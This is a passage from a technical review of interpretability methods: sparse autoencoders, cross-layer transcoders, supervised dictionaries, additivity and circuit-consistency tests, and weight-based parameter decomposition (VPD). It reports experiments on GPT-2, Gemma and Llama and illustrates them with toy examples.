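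The latents that copied neurons were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers trained with another random seed. But a typical one was active about a third as often as its neuron, so its coefficient was often zero when the neuron's output was not.

The other latents may still be meaningful. Many detected two-word phrases that no single neuron detected. Two latents that responded only to "red" combined several neurons, each of which also responded to other things. Such combinations may be real variables of the model, and by Olah's argument a low Jacobian match wouldn't rule that out. But the result means that good reconstruction is weak evidence for a latent's edges.

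### A circuit with a missing step

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a whole step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of the first two outputs is 1, and if c and d differ, one of the last two outputs is 1. The second layer adds all four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

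The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting graph has edges to the answer from the inputs, but none from the XOR values. A per-layer transcoder also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but it did recover the second-layer step.

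The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it increases only slightly when an active first-layer latent gets another decoder vector. If a latent has a coefficient of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, its joined decoder vector has length √2. With c = 1, its penalty is tanh(√2), or 0.89. Two separate latents that each write one of these vectors have a total penalty of 2 tanh(1), or 1.52. For N layers, the joined length grows as √N, while the number of separate latents grows as N. In a TopK transcoder, extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

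One suggested fix is to measure each decoder vector's length separately and add the lengths, so that two vectors of length 1 count as 2. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers.

In an online discussion of the toy model, another commenter asked for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the network give different answers, saying that faithfulness matters because an unfaithful account makes wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers liked the idea but replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The commenter still cared only about differences that lead to wrong predictions.

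Both sides should accept an intervention as a test. If we stop the XOR values from reaching the second layer, the network can no longer compute the answer. The graph implies that nothing would change, so its prediction is wrong even on the original 16 inputs.

A third commenter suggested that the circuit might not matter, because one layer can compute the whole function. The researcher answered that the network does use two steps, and that a transcoder is supposed to show how the network solves the task. This reply seems right if the goal is to find the network's intermediate steps, as it usually is with a circuit graph.

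### Evidence from language models

For language models, the researchers had no known circuit to compare with, so they looked for signs that computation had moved to early layers. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing transcoders to build graphs for several dozen prompts. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

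The shortcut would produce these patterns, but so would the intended use of a cross-layer transcoder. If one early latent correctly replaces ten copies of a feature, the later layers need fewer latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that write mostly to later layers resemble single neurons the least, and they took this as a preliminary sign of unfaithfulness. This sign is ambiguous too, because a latent that correctly merges neurons from several layers needn't resemble any one of them.

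The strongest evidence is a case study of the MIT software licence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, some latents promote forms of "sell", while others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more of them. The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling". In an invented licence, the same steering shifted predictions toward words such as "publishing" and "printing".

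The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb-list latents. Its "sell" latents received input mainly from latents in the first two layers, many of which respond to particular tokens. A researcher with this graph would conclude that the model had simply memorised the licence. The per-layer graph instead suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

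The third commenter objected that the case shows only that one transcoder missed one feature. The researcher replied that this was the point, because the penalty encourages transcoders to miss such middle-layer features, and said that more case studies were under way. The researchers also acknowledged that the model might use a lookup table, which would make the per-layer graph wrong. The steering results make it likely that the verb-list direction affects Gemma's predictions, but they don't show which earlier computations produce it. One example also can't show how often transcoders miss such features.

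### Copies of a feature and steps in a computation

Cross-layer transcoders are used because similar features often appear in many layers. Ameisen and colleagues mention that this may be because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by the stream's size, so information written early fades unless later layers write it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer graph represented them all with latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and prevents one missing latent from breaking the chain.

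But the same merging hid part of the computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph didn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission would be unfaithful if the original model works as the per-layer graph shows.

Merging copies and keeping intermediate steps can therefore conflict. Suppose layer 1 writes a feature at strength 1, and layer 2 adds another 0.5 in the same direction. One cross-layer latent, with decoder vectors of length 1 and 0.5, describes two different networks equally well:

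- In a network with parallel copies, both layers compute the feature from the same earlier input. Removing layer 1's contribution leaves 0.5.
- In a network with amplification, layer 2 reads what layer 1 wrote and adds half as much again. Removing layer 1's contribution leaves nothing.

The paper that gives the XOR example proposes blocking the connection between the layers to test whether merging is legitimate. If the behaviour survives, the layers hold parallel copies, and if it breaks, the later layer depends on an intermediate result. The test works for the XOR network, but blocking the connection would also break amplification, where both layers write the same feature. The paper also suggests checking whether the two layers write in different directions, which would distinguish amplification from a step that computes something new.

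The difference also affects interventions. Suppose we add the latent's decoder vectors at both layers of the network with amplification. Layer 2 responds to the 1 we added at layer 1 by writing 0.5, and we then add another 0.5. The total is 2 instead of 1.5 because the intervention counts layer 2's contribution twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers. However, this also blocks the network's own responses within that range, including any intermediate step that the graph has left out.

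## What do interventions on real models show?

In toy models, researchers know the true computation and can check a dictionary against it, but they rarely know the true computation in language models. One exception is a small grammatical task for which earlier work identified many of the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses and the variables these heads pass to one another. Researchers can therefore predict what should happen when they edit one of these variables.

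### Dictionaries built from labels

The task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where it appears. Others, called name movers, copy the name that occurs only once. Three variables therefore matter: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which name comes first.

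Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used labelled prompts to build a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for the indirect object "Mary" is

u_Mary = (average of a(x) over prompts where the indirect object is Mary) − (average of a(x) over all prompts)

The overall average plus three such vectors, each with a coefficient of 1, approximates any activation vector in the task. To change the indirect object, the researchers subtracted one name's vector and added another's. They compared this edit with a full swap, which replaces the activation vector with one from a prompt that contains the other name. The two interventions led to the same next token more than 80 percent of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence when the edit changes the subject, because the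 model often produced the same token without any intervention as it did with a full swap.

The researchers also split the name movers' attention scores into contributions from pairs of dictionary vectors. Most contributions were close to zero, and the large ones matched the known circuit. So on this narrow set of prompts, a sum of a few vectors can represent the variables and produce sensible circuit edges.

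Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs at the same places in the model, some on the task's prompts and others on general web text. For each edit, a greedy search removed or added a limited number of latents to bring the activation vector as close as possible to the one from the other prompt. The search did not use interpretations of the latents, so it did not penalise an SAE for having unfamiliar ones.

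A supervised edit removes one vector and adds another. The SAEs trained on the task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object by changing two to six latents. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more, and some of their edits replaced almost the entire reconstruction. These web-text SAEs did about as well as a baseline of task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed frozen at random values. The ordinary task-trained SAEs did much better than this baseline.

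Many of the SAEs' latents also matched simple descriptions, such as a particular name in a particular position. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only these latents often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed it.

The researchers had not tuned these SAEs thoroughly, and later results were better. In the published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that gated and TopK SAEs are competitive with the supervised dictionaries at controlling the model, at least when trained on the task. Both designs reduce shrinkage, which may help because removing a latent with a shrunken coefficient removes only part of the old name. The improvement could also come from better directions.

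### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues describe two ways SAEs can fail even when they reconstruct activations well. The first, occlusion, appeared in one name mover head's queries, the vectors that help determine which tokens the head attends to. These queries represent both the subject and the indirect object, and ablating either changed the gap between the two names' log-probabilities by about 0.5. But across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned latents for many indirect objects and few subjects.

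The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether this difference affected what the SAEs learned, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and retrained the SAEs. The number of subjects with their own latent rose steadily. SAEs therefore seem to learn larger features at the expense of smaller ones, even when the model uses both. A circuit graph built from an SAE trained on the original activations would have no node for many of the subjects that the head reads.

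Over-splitting occurs when an SAE divides a simple variable among many latents. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often split it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the groups barely overlapped. Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and training sets more often than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain them.

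Over-splitting is less of a problem for controlling a model than for explaining it. The greedy search can choose different latents for each prompt, which may be why the SAEs could still edit the order of the names. But a graph averaged over many prompts would divide one edge among ten or more nodes.

### Do the effects of latents add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested the common assumption that the effects of individual latents add together. They used six tasks in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 latents with the largest coefficients at one layer and token position. They then ran the model with 384 random subsets of these latents, subtracting z_i d_i for each latent left out and keeping the rest of the activation vector, including the SAE's error, the same.

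The measured response was a single number, such as the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Using 256 of the subsets, the researchers fitted

response ≈ constant + sum of the effects of the latents kept

and tested the fit on the other 128. The additivity residual is the share of the variance in the response that the formula fails to explain.

The median residual was between 1.5 and 8.2 percent in all 18 combinations of model and task. The predicted and actual orders of the subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised this to 0.996. These are good results for SAEs, but they come from fairly late layers. At layers 8 and 9, the median residuals were between 11 and 32 percent.

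As a baseline, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions using random rotations that preserved their sum and the subspace they spanned. The SAE's own contributions had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 comparisons. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the SAE's contributions and 0.120 for the rotated ones. On the number-comparison task in the same model, the medians were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

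Whether the effects of removing individual latents add up to the effect of removing them together can depend on the latents' directions. Suppose two later neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) and ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), and the response is the sum of their outputs. For the vector (1, 1), the response is 1. If the latents contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), removing either one lowers the response by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 1. If they contribute (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) instead, removing either one lowers the response by 0.7, but removing both still lowers it by only 1. The effects add up in the first case because each latent affects only one neuron.

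The lower residuals therefore suggest that SAE directions fit the later computation better than random mixtures do. However, part of the difference may arise because the rotations produce stranger activation vectors. The ordinary test multiplies each latent's contribution by 0 or 1. After rotation, the multiplier has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is below 0 or above 1 roughly a third of the time.

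A low residual is also weak evidence that the coefficients are right. Ma and colleagues prove that, for any dictionary, the residual is zero whenever the rest of the network responds linearly to the tested vectors. In the bear example with an even split, the effects of the bear and size latents on the size circuit add up exactly, although neither coefficient equals the value the circuit reads.

The sum of individual effects predicted the combined effect much less well for steering, in which researchers add decoder directions to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering latents from different layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of them. The latents' individual effects left 64 percent of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39 percent.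 Steering adds a direction whether or not its latent is active, and a change at one layer alters the input to all later ones.

### Does a latent have the same effect everywhere?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To keep reconstruction error out of the comparison, they measured each change from the logits the model produced when running on the SAE's full reconstruction.

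RAVEL is a benchmark for locating causal variables. In one of its tests, an intervention copies part of the model's internal state from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The intervention succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but leaves other attributes, such as the city's language, unchanged. A trained mask selects which SAE latents to copy. For the country variable, it selected 12,900 latents in a ReLU SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE. There are only about 200 countries, so the mask selected far more than one latent per country in all three SAEs.

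Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of the selected latents had measurable effects in at least eight contexts. Only 25 of them changed the logits in nearly the same direction each time. More often, the effects varied within a few dimensions, as they did for 14 percent of the ReLU latents, 36 percent of the TopK latents and 30 percent of the Matryoshka latents. More than half of the 10,632 fitted none of the researchers' categories, so the exact shares depend on the cut-offs the researchers chose.

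The other latents came from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from an earlier sequence or translating a word in the format of the examples. The researchers chose latents that were active on at least 90 percent of a task's examples. Of 239 selections, only three had effects in a consistent direction.

These latents still affected the model's accuracy. Removing nine TopK latents together cut accuracy on a word-classification task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other latents with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 percent on average. Removing the selected latents lowered accuracy more than removing such controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in one case accuracy fell by only 4.3 points.

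A latent can match a variable in the model and still have an inconsistent effect on the logits. In the task with Mary and John, changing the order variable makes GPT-2 favour John over Mary. With other names, the same change makes it favour a different token, so even a latent that matched this variable perfectly would affect the logits differently in almost every prompt. The results of Hoang and colleagues are a better argument against steering a model with one fixed direction than against treating latents as variables.

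Success on an editing benchmark is also weak evidence for the learned directions. According to Hoang and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders gave editing and probing results similar to those from trained SAEs. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods often steer models better than SAE latents do. The frozen-SAE result contrasts with the GPT-2 result, in which task-trained SAEs clearly beat those with frozen decoders, so the value of a trained dictionary seems to vary between tests.

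### Are circuits of latents consistent and specific?

If latents are the variables of a task, we might expect many of the same latents to matter in every example, and to matter less for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests both expectations on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers selected the 10 percent of units with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples. For latents, they used Gemma-2-2B and one SAE with about 16,000 latents at each of its 26 layers.

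On average, the task circuit covered 17.3 percent of the latents selected for a single example, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons. When the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, coverage was above 90 percent on every task. Most of the advantage of latents over neurons came from addition, where coverage was 41 percent for latents and 4 percent for neurons.

To measure specificity, the researchers compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with how much it lost on average when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. The difference was 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7 percent for neurons, but almost zero for whole heads and MLPs. Circuits of latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons but much smaller, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons.

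Low consistency could result from over-splitting or absorption, either of which could replace one general latent with many specific ones. But a correct dictionary would also use different latents for different names and numbers. In the task with two names, ablating the 256 latents in the shared circuit left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating the latents selected for each individual example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from example to example.

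A repeat of the consistency test on three tasks used SAEs with four times as many latents. If splitting were the main cause of inconsistency, coverage should have fallen. It stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. This weakens the case for splitting, but features may already have been split in the smaller SAEs.

### Replacing a whole layer's activations

In the certification framework of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, the intervention replaces a layer's activation vectors with their SAE reconstructions. The framework then uses the altered model to put an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

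R(original) ≤ R(altered) + ε + Δη

Here ε is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model running on full reconstructions. The researchers collect a pool of latents from one set of texts and use only those latents in the altered model. η is the probability that a new text needs a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Further terms allow for sampling error.

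The limit on the original model's loss is meant to test whether the SAE's reconstruction preserves enough information to say anything useful about the model. Researchers can measure that loss more precisely without an SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the limit as useful if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed at the layers first tested. In Llama, the result depended strongly on the layer. The original model's loss was 5.3 bits, and uniform guessing would give 17.0 bits:

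| Llama layer | Loss with SAE reconstruction | Same most likely token | Passes with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 bits | 0.8% | No |
| 16 | 10.7 bits | 18% | No |
| 20 | 8.7 bits | 36% | Yes |
| 30 | 6.2 bits | 67% | Yes |

The test is lenient, since layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the most likely token almost two thirds of the time. A failure doesn't necessarily mean the original SAE is flawed, because the researchers kept only the 64 largest latents on each input, even for SAEs trained with a different sparsity rule. GPT-2 small showed much less variation between layers.

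Passing the test also doesn't show whether individual latents have the right values, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out. All the dictionaries in the bear example would leave the model's loss unchanged, including those with the wrong values for size and furriness.

### Why a prediction fails

Suppose a researcher ablates a latent and the model's behaviour changes only half as much as expected. The coefficient may be wrong, for example because a parent latent has the value 0.5 and a child latent carries the other half. Or the coefficient may be right, but a threshold or another feature changes its effect later in the network. The ablation may also have created an activation vector that the network would never produce, causing later layers to respond unusually.

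These causes can look the same in the final output, but they predict different results in more detailed tests:

| Test | Wrong coefficient | Non-linear interaction | Unusual activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the later read-out value change by the expected amount? | No | Yes | Yes |
| If later layers respond linearly, do the latents' effects add up? | Yes | Does not arise | Does not arise |
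| Does the error shrink relative to the edit when the edit is smaller? | No | Usually | Usually |

The first test is the most direct because later computation can't distort the value being read. The split of GPT-2's attention scores comes closest to this test, but it used supervised vectors. Ma and colleagues, Hoang and colleagues, and the circuit study all measured the model's final answers or logits.

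When Ma and colleagues subtracted half of each latent's contribution instead of all of it, the additivity residual fell in eight of nine combinations of model and task. A wrong coefficient can't explain this by itself, because it would make the effect too large or too small by the same proportion at either size. Thresholds can produce this pattern. If a neuron computes ReLU(x − 0.5) and x starts at 1, removing the first half of x lowers the output by 0.5, and removing the rest does nothing. But a smaller edit also keeps the vector closer to its usual range, so this result doesn't show whether the residual comes from non-linear interactions or unusual activations.

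The GPT-2 experiments provide better evidence that a dictionary itself can be at fault. A full swap uses an activation vector that the model produced on another prompt, and it passes through the same later layers as an SAE edit. The supervised edits usually reproduced the full swap's result by removing one vector and adding another, so the later layers could respond correctly to a simple edit. When the 2024 SAEs needed many more latents or failed, the likely reason was how they had divided up the activation vector.

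Other controls help rule out general disruption. Hoang and colleagues' matched ablations removed the same number of latents, with similar strengths, and usually did little damage. The circuit study repeated its ablations of neurons and whole components using average values instead of zeros, which should usually be less disruptive. The resulting accuracy losses correlated strongly with the original ones, at 0.97 for components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The researchers did not repeat this test with latents.

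To separate the initial reconstruction error from its growth in later layers, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran Llama from both the original and the reconstructed vectors and compared the two runs after different numbers of layers. With early-layer SAEs, the runs already differed at the start and then diverged sharply. With late-layer SAEs, the difference started small and hardly grew, so having fewer layers left to run doesn't fully explain their advantage. This test can show that later layers amplify an error, but not whether they do so through ordinary non-linear interactions or because the reconstructed vector is unusual.

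An experiment could separate the three causes by recording the inputs to later neurons before and after an edit, and comparing the edited vector with similar vectors from real prompts. A wrong coefficient would show up in the neurons' inputs. If those inputs were right and a similar vector from a real prompt led to the same unexpected output, the likely cause would be a non-linear interaction. If the vector from the real prompt gave the expected output instead, the edit probably produced an unusual activation. Researchers would need to know which directions the later neurons read to run this experiment.

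## Can features be found from how the network uses them?

A model's weights determine which directions its later layers read, and its output shows which changes to an activation vector matter. An ordinary SAE doesn't learn from the weights or the output. Some newer methods keep the dictionary but train or select its latents using the model's output or gradients. Others get the read-out directions by decomposing the weights.

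### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction error from SAE training. They put the SAE's output in place of the activation vector, ran the remaining layers with frozen weights, and trained the SAE to minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ_i z_i

Here y and ŷ are the next-token probabilities of the original and altered models, KL measures how far apart they are, and φ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. An SAE can't lower this loss by representing variation that doesn't affect the output.

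It may, however, reach the right output by a route through the later layers that the original model doesn't take. A second version of the loss therefore adds the squared differences between the two models' activations at all later layers. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs on GPT-2 small that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in model's loss |
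|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

So an ordinary SAE uses many of its latents to represent things that matter little for the model's predictions. Training with the new losses took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

With the output-only loss, the network did take a different route to its output. Activations in later layers ended up much further from the original ones, and two random seeds gave quite different latents. Adding the later layers to the loss largely fixed both problems.

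End-to-end training doesn't solve the bear problem, though. One circuit reads size and another reads furriness, so the SAE still has to output (0.8, 0.6) to give both the right value. Every split of this vector between the bear latent and the attribute latents produces that output exactly, so the KL term and the later errors are always zero and only the L1 penalty differs between splits. The penalty is still lowest at λ = 1, where the size latent is zero even though a circuit reads 0.8. The new loss can remove latents for structure that no circuit reads, such as the unused curve in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, because the decoder no longer has to reproduce that structure.

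### Selecting latents by their effect

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds no term to the loss. The researchers train a Matryoshka SAE by reconstruction and use the model's gradients only between training runs, to decide which latents to keep. A latent's score on one token is

|z_i ⟨g, d_i⟩|

where g is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation vector and d_i has length one. They take the 99th percentile of each latent's scores and keep the smallest group of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total. The next run starts with the encoder rows of this group, the core, copied and frozen. Everything else starts afresh, including the core's decoder directions.

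After seven runs on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores. A new SAE kept using its distilled core throughout training, while a core of the same size made from random encoder rows almost stopped activating. SAEs built on the 197 latents scored better on several benchmarks, especially absorption, but their latents were much harder to explain when the SAE could activate only a few at a time.

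The selection step can miss wrong coefficients. If the size latent is inactive on bears, its score there is zero, however strongly a circuit reads size. It can still be selected for its score on houses. In the main version of the method, core latents are exempt from the sparsity limit, so the limit would not push a core that contained bear, size and furriness toward λ = 1. But the decoder would still have to rebuild the bear's vector, which rules out the read-out values 1, 0.8 and 0.6 as coefficients.

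### Splitting the weights

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* proposed first splitting the model's weights into simple circuits, then treating the directions those circuits read from and write to as the model's features. Bushnaq expected this to reveal both the animals and the attributes in his example.

The method that Bushnaq and colleagues later developed, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

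W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Applied to an activation vector, this becomes

W a ≈ Σ_c U_c ⟨V_c, a⟩

V_c is therefore a read-out direction, ⟨V_c, a⟩ is its read-out value, and U_c is the direction that the subcomponent writes. The V_c, weighted by their values, need not add up to a. The scale of a value is still a convention, since doubling V_c and halving U_c leaves the matrix unchanged. To compare subcomponents, the researchers multiply each value by the length of U_c.

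There are endlessly many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, even more so because VPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The method narrows them down with four requirements:

- The subcomponents must sum to the original weights. A remainder term covers any difference, and training keeps it small.
- As few subcomponents as possible should matter on any one input.
- On that input, removing the others in any combination, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.
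- Each subcomponent should be simple.

A rank-one subcomponent isn't necessarily simple. Bushnaq and colleagues found some that seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the read-out value was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty that is slightly higher for one subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens than for a pair that each matter on a quarter.

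VPD builds on two earlier methods by overlapping teams. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) introduced splitting a network's weights into a sum of sparsely used parts. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) scaled better than APD and used random ablations to test the parts. Both methods were demonstrated mainly on toy models.

### Ablation with an adversary

A second network, the causal-importance function, predicts how necessary each subcomponent is at each token. Its output g_c is 1 if the subcomponent has to stay and 0 if it can go. During training, the researchers replace each weight matrix with

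W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

and r_c is any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full weight, while one with importance 0 can have any weight between nothing and all of it. The output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the r_c. Since nobody can try them all, the researchers draw some at random and find others by gradient ascent, searching for the ablations that damage the output most.

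Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose two subcomponents write 1 and −1 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so they would seem unimportant, but removing either one changes the output by 1. The weaker test would also accept a lookup table with one subcomponent for each training text, important only on that text. The stricter rule excludes such a table because an ablation can leave the subcomponents for other texts on, which makes the output wrong.

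The importance function receives the activations from every layer and every token, including later ones. The sizes listed in the paper imply that it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A function this powerful could raise Bricken and colleagues' concern about methods that are "too strong", but it only determines which subcomponents have to stay. The read-out values come from the subcomponents and the model's activations. The pattern of which subcomponents stay could still carry hidden information, though the adversarial ablations make that harder.

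Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring complete robustness to adversarial ablations. In a layer with superposition, many inactive circuits add small positive and negative errors that mostly cancel. An adversary free to choose any ablations for each text could remove only the negative errors, so that the positive ones add up. The worst-case inputs in Garg and colleagues' proof similarly line up all the interference in one direction. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same ablations on a whole batch of texts, which makes the test more likely to find systematic flaws than errors specific to one input.

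The decomposition is still only partly robust. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, far more than enough to make a model useless. An importance of 0 is therefore a good guide to the effect of typical ablations, but it doesn't guarantee that adversarially chosen ones will leave the output unchanged.

### The bear in a weight matrix

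Suppose a layer has three neurons that read bear, size and furriness, with weight rows (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all three affect the model's output. The bear neuron subtracts 0.9 before its ReLU, so it responds to the bear but not to a large house, (1, 0), or a furry rug, (0, 1).

The decomposition we want has one subcomponent per neuron, and the three subcomponents' matrices sum to W. Their read-out values for the bear are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Nothing is counted twice, because each subcomponent writes to a different neuron.

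But two other decompositions also sum to W. In the first, one subcomponent reads size and writes 1 to the size neuron and 0.8 to the bear neuron, and another reads furriness and writes 1 to the furriness neuron and 0.6 to the bear neuron. In the second, one subcomponent reads the bear direction and writes to all three neurons, and a correction reads the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8). The correction reads zero for the bear.

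| Subcomponents read | Needed for bear | Needed for house | Needed for rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear, size and furriness | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Size and furriness | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bear and its perpendicular | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three decompositions pass the ablation test, and the one we want always needs at least as many subcomponents as the one that reads only size and furriness. If bears are common enough, the third decomposition needs the fewest, and none of its subcomponents read size. Requiring the subcomponents to sum to the weights therefore prevents double counting, but doesn't by itself identify the directions that individual neurons read.

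The method does better on the example of the thousand animals. Suppose one layer has a neuron for each animal and one for each attribute, and only three of the attribute neurons affect the output when the input mentions an elephant. If each neuron has its own subcomponent, that input requires four, one for the elephant neuron and three for the attribute neurons. If there are only attribute subcomponents, it requires all fifty, because the elephant neuron depends on their sum.

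Giving each animal a single subcomponent that writes to the animal's neuron and to all the attribute neurons would not work. One such subcomponent would be enough for the elephant on its own, but a thousand of them would add up to about twenty times the correct attribute weights. An ablation that left the other animals' subcomponents on would then overwhelm the attribute neurons. Shrinking each subcomponent's attribute output to a twentieth would correct the sum, but then the elephant would need the other animals' subcomponents too. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar argument for why VPD should not split features.

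Competition also disappears if the animal and attribute circuits use different weight matrices, because VPD decomposes each matrix separately. For example, an attention head can read size while an MLP neuron reads the bear direction.

It is unclear how often real decompositions are ambiguous, but runs with different random seeds agree only partly. When the researchers matched each read-out direction with the closest one from another run, the average cosine was 0.52. For written directions it was 0.48, and for untrained vectors 0.13. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, although those trained on the model's output did slightly worse than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

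### Results on a four-layer model

VPD decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. An average of 205 subcomponents mattered at each token. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72 with all subcomponents in place, and to 2.94 with only those of nonzero importance. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training. For comparison, the VPD paper cites a figure of 10 percent for GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE at a single layer, though the two models may have used their training compute with different efficiency.

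When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, per MLP output or by total parameters. The counting method matters because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers and VPD uses two matrices per MLP. However, the researchers called the comparison arguably unfair because VPD trains on the model's output, while transcoders usually train on activations.

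They therefore trained transcoders on the output too. Each replacement could receive either the original model's activations or activations that earlier replacements had already altered. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD:

| Method | Inputs as in training | The other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
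| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they get the kind of inputs they were trained on. They perform far worse on the other kind, which suggests that they learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying each MLP. This failure is better evidence for VPD than the original comparison, because a faithful replacement for an MLP should work equally well on both kinds of input.

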